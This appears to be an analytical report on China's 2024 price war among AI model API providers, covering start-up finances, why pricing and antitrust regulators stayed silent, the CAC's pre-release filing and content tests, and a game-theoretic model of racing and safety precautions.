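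SiliconFlow, a Beijing company that sells access to a range of models, had revenue of 55.3 million yuan in 2025 and spent 68.6 million on serving customers, for a gross margin of −24%. A year earlier it had made a small gross profit. SiliconFlow blamed the computing it needed to expand its cloud service quickly, so some of the loss may come from paying for capacity before enough customers arrived. Still, it is a second case of a provider losing money on service alone, and it occurred while Zhipu's API business was recovering.

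The best public evidence of below-cost sales concerns Zhipu and SiliconFlow, small firms that could hardly have driven Alibaba or ByteDance out of business. Neither was among the companies whose cuts put the most pressure on the market. A regulator worried about predatory pricing would have needed the large companies' internal figures, which SAMR, unlike outsiders, could have demanded.

### The investors behind the start-ups

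A start-up without cloud profits has to cover its losses with investors' money. Zhipu raised more than 8.3 billion yuan in eight rounds before its listing. In 2024 its operations used 2.24 billion yuan in cash, while financing brought in 3.31 billion.

Public shareholders began to fund part of Zhipu's losses in January 2026. Caixin's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025) reported that the company would issue 37.42 million new shares at HK$116.20, which valued it at HK$51.8 billion ($6.7 billion). The sale raised about HK$4.35 billion before fees, which would last roughly a year at Zhipu's rate of cash use in the first half of 2025, about 327 million yuan a month.

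Zhipu's net loss in the first half of 2026 was 12% smaller than a year before, but the improvement came from accounting. Before the listing, early investors held rights to have their shares bought back, and Zhipu counted increases in the value of those rights as losses. Excluding that item, share-based pay and listing costs, the loss grew by 12%. Zhipu had doubled its prices, but investors were still funding the company.

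Part of the money came from the state, according to an article on the brokerage site Webull that lists state-owned capital among Zhipu's backers, alongside industrial and venture investors. The source is thin and gives no amounts, but the Chinese state clearly takes an interest in Zhipu. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) credited the company with leading an alliance that works on national AI infrastructure with ten South-East Asian countries and ten Belt and Road countries. Public bodies are also among Zhipu's customers.

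### The state as shareholder and referee

Zhang argued that a state which invests in AI companies and buys from them will regulate them leniently. But a price war can give a state shareholder an interest in stricter regulation. Zhipu's API margin turned negative after the large private companies cut their prices, so an official who wanted to protect the state's investment in Zhipu had a reason to stop the cuts.

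The state also had money at stake in the cloud market, where state-owned China Telecom and China Mobile compete with Alibaba and Tencent. According to Caixin, China Telecom overtook Tencent in the second half of 2023 to become the third-largest provider of basic cloud computing, with 12.9% of the market. Free models that drew customers back to the private companies threatened that gain.

Zhipu's own conduct complicates the matter, because a general campaign against below-cost sales would have caught a company the state had helped to fund.

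The level of government that holds the shares also matters. A city's investment fund may want higher prices for the developer it owns, but it cannot give orders to SAMR in Beijing, and SAMR earns nothing when the fund does well. Lin's account of provinces that back their own champions against national priorities suggests that the state's different investors would often have conflicting interests.

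Zhipu's state backers also had more to lose from delays in its model development than from low token prices. API sales made up only 15.5% of Zhipu's revenue in 2024, and investors who valued the company at $6.7 billion despite its losses were paying for its future models. A rule that delayed the next model by six months would have hurt the state backers far more than a low price for the current one. Zhang's argument is therefore more convincing for release checks and safety rules than for prices. If regulators did not intervene on prices in 2024, the state's shareholdings alone do not explain why.

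### Fewer developers and the pace of the race

王 and 王 warned that the price war could force start-ups out of the market, since they might run out of cash if they matched the cuts and lose their customers if they didn't. Zhang Tong of Gartner said that after DeepSeek's disclosure, less efficient developers would find it harder to raise money and would then have to cut costs or leave the market.

Zhipu's accounts make the funding explanation the more convincing one. The company spends more than 2 billion yuan a year on research, so losing a few million on tokens does not ruin it. But low prices reduce what investors can expect to earn from the next model, and start-ups depend on investors to pay for it.

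If the price war did leave fewer developers, one could argue that it slowed the race without any action by the state. Each remaining company would have fewer rivals, and officials would have fewer companies to watch. 王 and 王 worried instead that forced exits would make Chinese AI less innovative.

The argument assumes that the weakest companies set the pace, which seems unlikely. A race needs only two well-funded developers, and the price war favoured those with the most money. When Zhipu listed in January 2026, Yicai Global's *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut* still counted six leading start-ups: Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot AI, 01.AI, Baichuan and StepFun. The two that were going public had increased their research spending, Zhipu by 45% in 2025 and MiniMax by 30% in the first nine months of that year, compared with the same periods of 2024. Zhipu's research spending rose another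 34% from a year earlier in the first half of 2026, and it had set aside about 70% of its share sale proceeds for research on more capable models.

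## What Chinese officials said and did about the price war in 2024

SAMR, the NDRC, MIIT and the CAC appear to have said nothing in public about the price cuts of 2024, and no case, summons or warning over them is publicly known. Officials almost certainly knew about the cuts, since the companies advertised them. Whether they chose to stay silent depends partly on what the law would have allowed them to do.

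### The ban on dumping

The broadest legal tool was the National People's Congress' *Pricing Law of the People's Republic of China* (1997), in force since 1998. It leaves most prices to the market, but Article 14 forbids companies of any size to dump goods below production cost. A regulator has to show that the company priced below cost to drive out rivals or monopolise the market, and that the sales disrupted normal business and harmed the state or other companies.

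The free models from Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek met the price condition. According to 王 and 王, Baidu opened its free models for long-term use and iFlytek promised to keep Spark Lite free permanently, so these two companies would also have struggled to call their offers a short promotion.

Whether developers sold paid models below cost depended on what counts as production cost, which the law does not define. Almost every developer did if production cost includes a share of training and research, but perhaps only some did if it covers only inference. In *价格行为规制的法理逻辑*, published a year before the price war, Liu Kai (2023) called for clearer limits to the dumping rule. He thought regulators should put the freedom to set prices first and step in only where particular circumstances harm the public interest.

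Officials would have found it harder to prove a company's purpose in cutting prices than to prove its costs. Each company could say that it wanted cloud customers, user data or heavier use of its model. A company that cut its price hours after a rival could add that it was only defending its business. Officials would have needed internal documents to show otherwise, and the Pricing Law allows them to inspect and copy such documents.

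In disputes between companies, Chinese courts had tolerated below-cost sales. *购物节大促期间低于成本促销不构成不正当竞争* (何 and 吴, 2024) describes a speaker retailer that sued a rival over the prices of 13 products before the 2021 Double Eleven shopping festival. Two Beijing courts rejected the claim because a brief discount was normal at that time of year and could not drive out competitors. In another case, a Shanghai court accepted that a company may sell a new product below cost to introduce it. These courts applied unfair competition law, but an AI company could have made the same arguments to a pricing official. ByteDance, for instance, was launching a new product when it set its price in May.

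A company could also have argued that Article 14's dumping clause did not apply to API access, because that clause mentions only goods and API access looks more like a service. The article's clauses on price discrimination and disguised price changes mention both goods and services.

Even a successful case might have cost a large company little. Under the State Council's penalty rules for pricing offences, the fine can reach five times the illegal gains, but where there are no gains it is between 100,000 and 1 million yuan. A company that loses money on every token may have no illegal gains, in which case the maximum fine would be 1 million yuan (about $140,000). Baidu's cloud business took in 4.7 billion yuan in a single quarter. In serious cases officials could also suspend the business or have its licence revoked, but that would have been an extreme response to low software prices.

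Regulators could therefore have brought a dumping case against the free models, but they would probably have failed to prove that the companies had the purpose the law requires. The Pricing Law offered few other options. Its powers to cap prices and profit margins apply when important goods become more expensive, and its provision for protective minimum prices covers farm products.

### The rule for dominant companies

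The Anti-Monopoly Law, as amended in 2022, forbids a dominant company to sell below cost without a valid reason. Its fines are much larger, at 1 to 10% of the previous year's sales. A company is dominant if it can control prices or other terms in a market, or keep competitors out. The law presumes dominance when one company has at least half the market, two together have at least two-thirds, or three together have at least three-quarters. The two joint presumptions do not apply to a company with less than a tenth of the market, and any company can rebut a presumption with evidence.

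No company with usable figures had close to half the market. Zhipu had about 6% of the 2024 market, which Frost & Sullivan estimated at 5.3 billion yuan. Baidu's generative AI revenue, which included services other than language models, would have equaled about a quarter of that market if it had continued all year at its first-quarter rate. Revenue is a poor measure of market share when some models are free, but SAMR's 2023 rules on abuse of dominance (*禁止滥用市场支配地位行为规定*) also allow it to measure share by volume.

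Those rules make it easier to treat several companies as jointly dominant if they sell similar products and behave alike. Chinese models were similar in 2024, and 王 and 王 found no clear leader among them. But companies that undercut one another within hours are unlikely to qualify as jointly dominant.

SAMR would first have had to define the market. Chen and Dong (2025) explain in *Exploration of the Market Competition Governance Architecture for AI General-purpose Large Models* that this is difficult because general models compete with specialised ones, the technology changes quickly, and a company can draw its strength from a group of connected businesses. The definition can affect whether a company is found to be dominant. According to Gibson Dunn's *Antitrust in China* (2025), the Supreme People's Court ruled in late 2024 that the ride-hailing company Didi belonged to a wider market that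 included taxis booked online, and that it was not dominant there.

The cost test also favored sellers. SAMR's rules focus on average variable cost, which is the costs that change with output divided by the quantity sold. Training a model costs the same however many tokens the company later sells, so the test leaves training out. In the second half of 2024, Zhipu spent about 12% more on serving its API customers than they paid. If slightly more than a tenth of that spending was fixed, such as salaries that don't depend on usage, its average price still covered its average variable cost.

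A dominant company could also have defended itself by showing that it was promoting a new product for a reasonable period. The rules also require officials to consider innovation, national security and the benefit to customers. An antitrust case over token prices had almost no chance under these conditions.

The same law made it difficult for the companies to end the price war themselves. It forbids competitors to fix prices and trade associations to arrange it. Kai-Fu Lee could keep his own price high, but he could not safely have asked Alibaba and Baidu to agree to do the same. The law exempts some agreements, including those that relieve a severe fall in sales during a downturn, but only if they do not seriously restrict competition and they let consumers share the benefit. In practice, only the state could have halted the price cuts across the industry.

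### The new rules on online competition

On 6 May 2024, the day DeepSeek released V2, SAMR issued its provisional rules on unfair competition online (*网络反不正当竞争暂行规定*). It explained them publicly on 11 May, the day Zhipu cut its price and four days before ByteDance did. The timing was a coincidence, since the consultation draft dates from August 2021, according to Fangda's *Antitrust China Annual Review 2024*.

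Cheng (2024), in *Internet sector anti-unfair competition regulation launched*, highlighted the regulation's rules on false advertising, traffic hijacking and the malicious acquisition of data. The regulation also covers fake reviews and attacks on competitors' reputations, but it does not forbid selling below cost. China's unfair competition law banned that practice from 1993 until 2017, when legislators removed the ban. By then they regarded the practice as a matter for antitrust law, according to 何 and 吴, although courts could still consider it under a general clause on fair dealing.

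The rules came into force on 1 September, too late to cover the May price cuts, but they might have applied to some of the companies' later advertising. ByteDance's 99.3% claim for Doubao Pro in May had relied on a selective average. In December, it advertised its vision model as 85% cheaper than the industry average. If that average was equally selective, SAMR could have investigated the claim as misleading, though such a case would have changed only the advertisement, not the price.

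In its explanation of 11 May, the week the price war began, SAMR named encouraging innovation as its first drafting principle. It said that clearer tests would help to avoid improper interference in free competition, which could hold back technology. The explanation does not mention the prices of AI models, but these priorities suggest that SAMR was not preparing a campaign against price cuts.

| Legal tool | What SAMR had to show | Main obstacle in 2024 | Likely result |
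|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing Law | Price below cost, intent to drive out rivals, disruption and harm | Intent, and possibly the limit to goods | Possible against free models, but weak |
| Anti-Monopoly Law | Dominance, price below cost and no valid reason | No dominant seller | Almost certain failure |
| Online competition rules | A listed unfair practice, such as misleading advertising | No ban on low prices | Possible against advertising only |

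### What the regulators did with their year

The law more easily explains why SAMR opened no formal case than why it gave no warning. According to Fangda, officials had been using a system of letters since late 2023 to remind companies of the rules, invite them to an interview or announce an investigation. The antitrust office in Jiangxi province alone sent 32 reminder letters in the first half of 2024. SAMR itself wrote to suppliers of five car brands and to a patent pool.

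Formal enforcement concentrated on other industries. Gibson Dunn lists public utilities, energy suppliers, building materials and, above all, cars, where national and local officials acted against more than 64 companies and associations. It describes no enforcement cases about AI prices. The law firm Han Kun's *反垄断领域 2024年度盘点* (2025) likewise found that enforcement centred on sectors close to people's daily lives and that antitrust supervision of internet platforms was relatively steady. The National Anti-Monopoly Bureau highlighted local protectionism and the division of the national market in the preface to its annual report, *中国反垄断执法年度报告 (2024)*.

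When Alibaba cut its prices in May, it was in the last months of a three-year compliance programme supervised by SAMR. The programme followed the agency's 2021 decision to fine Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for preventing merchants from selling on rival platforms. On 30 August 2024 SAMR recognised Alibaba's efforts and announced that the company had completed the programme. The programme did not concern token prices, so the announcement did not endorse the cuts. But SAMR had a direct channel to Alibaba throughout the first wave and gave no public sign of displeasure.

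Regulators may still have given a private warning, since Fangda reports that they used confidential warnings more in 2024. If Alibaba received one, it had little effect. Alibaba's chief executive promised further price cuts at a public conference in September, and the company made them in December. Alibaba had just completed three years of supervision, so it would have been reckless to do this against SAMR's clear wishes.

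The start-ups could also have sought an investigation. The Anti-Monopoly Law requires officials to investigate a written complaint that includes facts and evidence. In August 2024 the Shanghai regulator fined Sumscope, a financial data company, 4.53 million yuan in a case that began with a tip-off. There is no known complaint about token prices. It would have been awkward for Zhipu to make one because it had cut its own price before the large companies did.

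### What state-linked publications wrote

The closest thing to a ministry's view came from CCID, a think tank affiliated with MIIT. Two of its researchers, both surnamed Wang (王), expected the cuts to squeeze start-ups in the short term, lead to more and cheaper applications in the medium term, and increase demand for cloud computing in the long term. They compared falling token prices with Chinese mobile data prices, which had fallen from as much as 10,000 yuan per gigabyte to about 1 yuan. They said that fall had helped make WeChat, short video and live streaming possible.

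The think tank, which is close to the industry ministry, was less comfortable with price as the main form of competition and wanted the authorities to steer companies towards competing on technology. It recommended more research into model designs, common tests so that customers could compare models, better datasets and more support for start-ups. It saw the harm to small companies but proposed helping them compete rather than stopping large companies from cutting prices, and it did not ask for a minimum price or an investigation.

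Science and Technology Daily, the science ministry's newspaper, took a similar position in June 2024. An article by 吴 and 崔 presented the cuts as an opportunity for companies to use AI in their businesses, but also reported fears that service would get worse, that developers would spend less on research and that competition would turn vicious. It ended by advising developers to make their models good as well as cheap. The article quoted no regulator on the price cuts. The only official it cited was the head of the National Data Administration, for a count of Chinese models from March, before the price war.

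By March 2025, the tone in China Daily, a state-owned newspaper, was more confident. Li quoted Zhang Tong of Gartner as saying, "Low pricing doesn't mean losses." Zhang called the pressure on less efficient developers a "catfish effect." Gartner also forecast that by 2027 the average price of generative AI access would fall below 1% of its level at the time. Another Gartner analyst cautioned that the forecast applied to models of constant quality and that the most advanced models would still sell at a premium.

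None of these articles had the authority of an agency's statement, but they carry some weight because state-linked publications seldom praise for long what the leadership is trying to stop. Together, the publications welcomed the wider use that low prices would bring and worried about the start-ups, a position somewhere between tolerating the price war and welcoming it.

### Public money for computing

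Local governments were meanwhile using their own money to make AI cheaper, for example through vouchers. A compute voucher pays part of a company's bill for computing power, and a model voucher pays part of its bill for using a model. Such subsidies would be stronger evidence than newspaper articles that the state welcomed the price war, because the state has to spend money on them.

Chen and Dong describe local subsidies for computing as a regular part of Chinese AI policy, but give no amounts. They worry that cities restrict the money to local companies and set different rates, which could divide the national market. They also report that the 87 AI computing centres under monitoring in China by the end of July 2024 ran at only about 30% of capacity on average. They compare building these centres to an arms race.

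A local official with a half-empty computing centre had a reason to like cheap models, since more customers would use more of the centre's chips. The price war also made any subsidy for model use go further. If a city gave out model vouchers worth 1 million yuan, they would buy 50 billion input tokens at Qwen-Long's old price of 20 yuan per million. After Alibaba cut the price to 0.5 yuan, the same vouchers would buy 2 trillion, or 40 times as many.

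The subsidies are evidence that parts of the state encouraged the use of AI. They are weaker evidence that those parts encouraged the price war, because Chen and Dong do not link the subsidies to price cuts. If a city would have paid the same subsidy without a price war, it was following its existing policy. SAMR had some reason to object to the subsidies. Rules in force since August 2024 require governments to check their own policies for harm to competition, and Fangda expected stricter enforcement to disrupt some subsidies.

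### Why officials left the price war alone

Six explanations for the inaction are plausible, and several could be true together. They differ in what they imply about other price wars.

| Explanation | What it predicts for later price wars |
|---|---|
| Costs really fell | Officials act where companies cut prices further than their costs |
| No company was dominant | Officials stay out of any market with several strong rivals |
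| Officials wanted wide use of AI | Officials protect cheap supply of whatever they want the economy to adopt |
| Officials were restoring business confidence | Large private companies get gentle treatment until confidence returns |
| China was competing with the United States | AI companies keep their freedom for longer than companies in other industries |
| SAMR was short of staff | Officials hold talks but open few formal cases |

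The falling-cost explanation fits DeepSeek best and the free models poorly. SAMR could not have known how far the other companies' costs had fallen without seeing their figures, so if officials relied on this reasoning, they were trusting the companies' own claims.

The lack of a dominant company explains why there was no antitrust case, but little else. Officials can apply the Pricing Law or call companies in for an informal talk even when no company is dominant. They later intervened in an industry with several strong rivals. In February 2025, SAMR called in seven companies, including three competing solar manufacturers, to discuss price wars, according to Trivium China's *Beijing commits to “proactively” cracking down on enduring industrial price wars* (2025).

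The wish to spread AI through the economy is a more persuasive explanation for why regulators did not force token prices up. 王 and 王, Science and Technology Daily and the local subsidies all support this explanation, and a regulator that raised prices would have worked against other parts of the government. But officials also wanted solar panels and electric cars to spread, and they still came to see the price wars in those industries as a problem. According to Trivium China, this was because cut-throat competition had sharply reduced the returns on research and development. Officials who want adoption may therefore tolerate a price war only until they believe it is damaging the producers.

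After the crackdown of 2020 to 2022, officials needed to win back investors. China Policy's *'lowest price across the web' may constitute abuse of dominance* describes a move from a "regulatory storm" to "normalised supervision" in 2022, and SAMR's approval of Alibaba's compliance in August 2024 fits that description. The preface to *中国反垄断执法年度报告 (2023)*, by the National Anti-Monopoly Bureau, presented antitrust enforcement as a way to stimulate the market. Concern for investors explains why SAMR avoided a punitive case, since shareholders fear fines and sudden bans. But it could equally have justified ending the price war by quietly asking companies to stop selling at a loss, which might have pleased shareholders.

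Competition with the United States gave officials a reason to treat AI differently from other industries. Chen and Dong argue for tolerant regulation of large models partly because American export controls could force Chinese developers to use inferior technology and slow their progress. SAMR's actions in other technology cases are consistent with such priorities. In May 2024, the month of the deepest price cuts, it called in the merger of two American software companies, Synopsys and Ansys, although the deal was below the threshold for review. Later that year it opened an investigation into the American chip maker Nvidia.

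Rivalry with America could also have given officials a reason to stop the price cuts, if the cuts left Chinese developers with less money for research. Zhipu's accounts suggest that this danger was small in 2024, because its losses on tokens were tiny compared with its research budget. Officials may have judged that the price war was doing little harm to the national effort, but they left no public record of such a judgement.

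Staff shortages were real, but they cannot explain the lack of even a reminder letter. Chen and Dong cite the market regulators' limited manpower as one reason governments review most of their own policies for harm to competition. SAMR also closed 643 merger reviews in 2024, according to Gibson Dunn, and one cleared with conditions took 512 days. A long inquiry into the inference costs of a dozen companies would have been a burden, but a letter takes little work, and an agency that could choose to review the merger of Synopsys and Ansys had some capacity for matters it considered important.

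Officials' silence during eight months of AI price cuts may have come from slowness rather than a decision to favour AI. Trivium China dates the price war in clean technology to 2022 and says that until February 2025 Beijing had been reluctant to do much more than talk about it. If officials needed more than two years to act against losses in solar power, their silence on AI was not unusual.

Officials became more active from 2025. In July of that year, the NDRC and SAMR published a draft amendment to the Pricing Law, which *Amendment Bill of the PRC Pricing Law (Draft for Comments)* (Mok, 2025) summarises as a ban on dumping below cost. In October, the two agencies promised more cost investigations (*Chinese Regulators Unveil Measures to Rein in Price Wars*, Bloomberg Government, 2025). In June 2026, MIIT and SAMR summoned carmakers and told them to stop selling below cost (*两部门约谈车企*, 环球网,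 2026).

This change makes a later AI price war more informative than the one in 2024. If AI companies again sold below cost while officials were acting against carmakers, slowness and staff shortages would no longer explain why officials spared AI. Intervention would support the explanation that officials tolerated the 2024 price cuts because costs were falling, since they would now be distinguishing real savings from subsidies. Continued silence would support the explanations that officials wanted AI to be widely adopted or wanted Chinese developers to compete with American ones. A consumer giveaway would help to separate those two explanations, because free entertainment does less than cheap business software to spread AI through industry but can still help a Chinese developer grow.

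## Government checks before release while prices fell

SAMR left prices alone in 2024, but the CAC examined the same companies' models before the public could use them. This is the best evidence that the Chinese state restrains AI racing, because officials could hold back a release until the model satisfied them. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes a Financial Times report from July 2024, two months into the price war, which said the CAC had forced ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and 01.AI to take part in a review. ByteDance and Alibaba had cut prices sharply while 01.AI had refused to, so a company's pricing apparently did not affect whether it faced review.

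### Which services must register

The CAC's authority comes from China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect on 15 August 2023. The measures cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. If a service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", its provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm.

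*SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* reports that, in practice, officials apply this phrase to public-facing generative AI in general. Bit Wise, the pseudonymous ChinaTalk contributor who wrote it, interviewed Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024 who had guided AI companies through the process. They described two parallel procedures. Companies usually begin with algorithm registration, which dates from 2022 and is largely a formality. Public chatbots and image generators then go through large-model filing, in which officials test the model before launch. The Interim Measures do not mention this tougher procedure, and one lawyer said that the practice came first and formal law-making may follow later.

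The double procedure helps explain why two specialists reached opposite conclusions. Zhang wrote that many companies only had to register their assessments with local CAC offices. Sheehan wrote that regulators had turned registration into something like licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. The interviews support Sheehan on large-model filing.

### What companies submit and what officials test

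A filing guide from Guangzhou's city government describes the process. A company gets a form from the provincial CAC office and returns it with a safety assessment report, its service agreement and privacy policy, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also provides test accounts so officials can see how the model behaves with and without its additional content filters. The provincial office checks the documents and tests the model. If it approves, the national CAC reviews everything again and issues a filing number. Otherwise the company changes the documents or the model and resubmits.

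The company's own assessment follows *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical standard that TC260, a national cybersecurity committee, released about two months before the price war. The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting subversion or separatism, and nine are kinds of discrimination. Five are commercial offences such as disclosing trade secrets, seven concern personal rights such as privacy, and two concern inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

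The standard recommends a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with at least 50 for each political or discrimination risk and at least 20 for each other risk. Companies also need separate banks of questions the model should refuse and questions it should answer.

| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | 96% free of the listed risks |
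| Training data, with software | 10% of all the data | 98% free of the listed risks |
| Generated answers, by hand, by keyword and by classifier | 1,000 questions for each method | 90% free of the listed risks |
| Questions to refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

A model could therefore give 100 unacceptable answers in a sample of 1,000 and still pass, but it could refuse only 15 of 300 legitimate questions. The legitimate questions included some about China's political system, history and national heroes, so a company could not pass by making its model refuse everything political. It needed fairly precise control over the answers, but Toner, Xiao and Ding had pointed out a year earlier that the available methods were imprecise.

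Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, iFlytek and Zhipu, which all cut prices in May 2024, had helped draft the standard that their own models had to meet. Under the standard, providers should also pay attention to long-term risks, including AI that can deceive humans, replicate itself or help people create biological weapons. But none of these is among the 31 risks, and the standard sets no pass mark for them.

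### How long approval took

An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou said the government's tests took months and involved trial and error, according to The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values*. In February 2026, Beijing officials said one-on-one guidance had cut the city's average filing time from four months to two, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The four-month average is probably the best guide to 2024, though it may describe a later period.

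One lawyer told Bit Wise that a model cannot really fail the government's checks, because the company can always adjust it and try again. Some companies may spend a long time doing that. In May 2024, the month the price war began, the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr estimated that only about 45% of the country's 305 models had registered. Research institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have wanted to release them. Even excluding those 60, more than 100 models were unregistered, although some of their developers may not have applied either.

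### How the rules treated API sales

The exemption for enterprise AI covers organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, but the definition of a provider explicitly includes companies that supply the technology through APIs. The exemption is therefore narrower than Zhang's reading, in which it left much of the API market outside the rules. The law firm Covington (2023) warned that the Measures leave "to the public" undefined and could cover both the developer of a model and the company that offers it to consumers.

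DeepSeek's platform terms (2024) show why the line between public and non-public use is hard to draw. The terms, updated nine days after the company released V2, offer individuals and businesses API access for developing applications, which may or may not reach the public.

Officials seem to have taken a broad view of which products needed the tougher filing, since industry insiders told Bit Wise that it might extend to some products meant only for enterprises. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* counts 3,739 registered generative AI tools in April 2025, including 1,104 business tools with API access, so API sellers did register in large numbers. But 3,234 of the 3,739 records were from the older system, in which registration is mostly paperwork, so the count does not show how many of the business tools officials had tested.

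The customer's obligations depended on what it built. A bank that used an API only to sort complaints internally had nothing to file. A company that built a public chatbot on someone else's model had to choose one that the developer had filed, then register its own application. Registration was less demanding than the developer's filing, and any number of customers could register applications built on the same model. Under the Guangzhou guide, these companies do not have to submit a safety assessment report. By the end of 2024, local CAC offices had registered 105 such applications, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*.

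### From Ernie's filing to a customer's application

Baidu filed Ernie twice, once for its consumer app and website and once for the products it sells to enterprises. Suppose that after Baidu made Ernie Speed and Ernie Lite free, a tutoring company used Speed to build a homework chatbot for the public.

| Stage | What officials could do | What could prompt them |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu develops Ernie internally | Little, since the Interim Measures do not yet apply | No public service exists |
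| Baidu files Ernie | Test it and withhold approval | Unacceptable answers or poor documents |
| Baidu adds Speed and Lite | Inspect them or ask for a changed filing | A significant change to the service |
| Baidu makes them free | Nothing under the filing rules, though SAMR could use pricing law | Sales below cost |
| The tutoring company launches its chatbot | Refuse to register it | An unfiled model or content problems |
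| Pupils use the chatbot | Order corrections, then suspend the service | Illegal content or other violations |

The government check was weakest when Baidu added new versions of its models. The technical standard requires only that the company have a procedure for reassessing a model in-house after an important update. It is unclear whether Baidu's Speed and Lite models needed their own filings.

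The price cut needed no approval. The Interim Measures forbid companies to use algorithms, data or platforms for monopoly or unfair competition, but the filing procedure includes no check on prices. The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms do address price, as Han Kun notes, but only to stop companies from charging individual consumers unreasonably different prices.

Officials who can informally withhold approval could still have punished a company for cutting prices by delaying its next model. Zhipu's case shows no sign of this. Deng reported in December 2024, seven months after Zhipu cut its price, that the CAC's Beijing branch had registered another Zhipu model.

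### Approvals during the price war

The number of registered services rose from 64 at the end of 2023 to 188 in August 2024 and 302 that December, according to CAC figures (Cui, *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*, 2025). It reached 748 by the end of 2025 (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026). The CAC added 48 services in January and February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*, 2026) and 72 in March and April (Digital Policy Alert, notice of 13 May), bringing the total to 868.

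| Period | New services | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| January to August 2024 | 124 | About 16 |
| September to December 2024 | 114 | About 29 |
| 2025 | 446 | About 37 |
| January and February 2026 | 48 | 24 |
| March and April 2026 | 72 | 36 |

Approvals sped up during the price war, and the monthly rate almost doubled in the last four months of 2024. Companies did not necessarily wait less, because applications may have grown just as quickly. But the CAC wanted to make filing easier. One lawyer told Bit Wise that the agency was struggling with the volume and was considering full review for high-risk models only. In August 2024 its head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to improve the filing process and reduce companies' compliance costs. He did not present this as a response to the price war, but an agency that wanted to slow the competition is unlikely to have made that promise then.

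### A brake on release or a filter for content

The argument that registration restrains racing rests on the testing it requires as well as the months of waiting. The filing rules set a minimum of testing that a company cannot drop in a price war. However little it earns per token, it must check its training data, write test questions and correct the model until officials accept it. This restrains racing in a fairly strict sense, because a rival cannot gain an advantage by skipping the work, at least for a public chatbot.

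The government's checks are mostly about content. All the insiders who spoke to Bit Wise agreed that content security was central to the official tests. A developer could make its model much more capable, or sell it at a loss, without becoming more likely to fail.

The wait also delays each release without necessarily slowing the race. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every six months and each one spends four months in review. Every model reaches the public four months late, but a new one still arrives every six months. The pace of releases falls only if the review takes engineers away from the next model or if the queue keeps growing. Companies can also earn money while they wait. Bit Wise suggests that the higher hurdles for public products could lead them to focus on business customers or launch abroad in the meantime. If that happened in 2024, the checks may have added to the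 competition for API customers.

If the state had wanted less competition, it could have approved fewer models. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, complained in 2023 that China did not need 100 large models, but by the end of 2024 the CAC had registered about 300 services. Local officials also compete over how many models are registered in their areas. The Beijing government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026) presents the city's 30% share of registered models as an achievement.

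During the price war, the government's checks are better described as a filter. They delayed public releases and made companies control what their models said, but let the companies decide what to charge and how capable to make their models.

### The features that companies withdrew in 2026

Two years later the CAC made the same companies give up a popular product. In April 2026 it and four other departments issued rules on human-like AI services that offer users sustained emotional interaction, according to GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026). The rules took effect on 15 July and require providers to warn against excessive use and step in when they detect addiction.

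Tencent removed custom companions from its Yuanbao chatbot in June. The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas* reports that Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao followed in July. Doubao had more than 300 million monthly users, and some users protested at losing their chat histories. According to Yicai's *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features*, both companies blamed uncertainty about the new rules. They may therefore have withdrawn more than the rules required, which is a sensible precaution when a regulator can suspend the whole service.

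The Carnegie Endowment (2026) had described the draft as a significant expansion beyond content control to wider social harms. The CAC was also removing products after launch. In July 2026 it announced that the first phase of a campaign against AI abuses had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant products, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). Most of these were presumably small applications, since the national register listed fewer than 900 services that spring.

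ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had all cut their prices in 2024, so the state probably did not fail to act then because it lacked power over them. The Next Web's *ByteDance and Alibaba kill custom AI companions as China's new rules bite* (2026) points out that the companion rules also left workplace and productivity agents alone. Officials restricted a use of AI they considered harmful to people, but not the uses they wanted businesses to adopt, which the 2024 price cuts had also made cheaper.

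## Whether cheap models led to faster release and less safety testing

The CAC's tests set a minimum standard for content. A developer that wanted to save money or time after May 2024 could still have skipped other tests, such as checking whether its model helps hackers, or released new versions sooner. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyzes when competition gives developers a reason to take fewer safety precautions.

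### A race between two developers

In the model, several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

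Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* enmity. It is 0 for a team that does not mind who wins and 1 for a team that finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose firm A has a capability of 0.8 and firm B has 0.5, both know this, and *e* is 0.5. If A chooses a safety level of 0.9, its score is −0.1, and B can beat it with a safety level just under 0.6. Winning is then worth almost 0.6 to B, while letting A win is worth 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45, so B cuts its precautions. A has to lower its safety level to 0.6, where B gains nothing by racing because it would need a safety level below 0.3 to win, and letting A win is already worth 0.3. A therefore wins, with a 40% chance of disaster.

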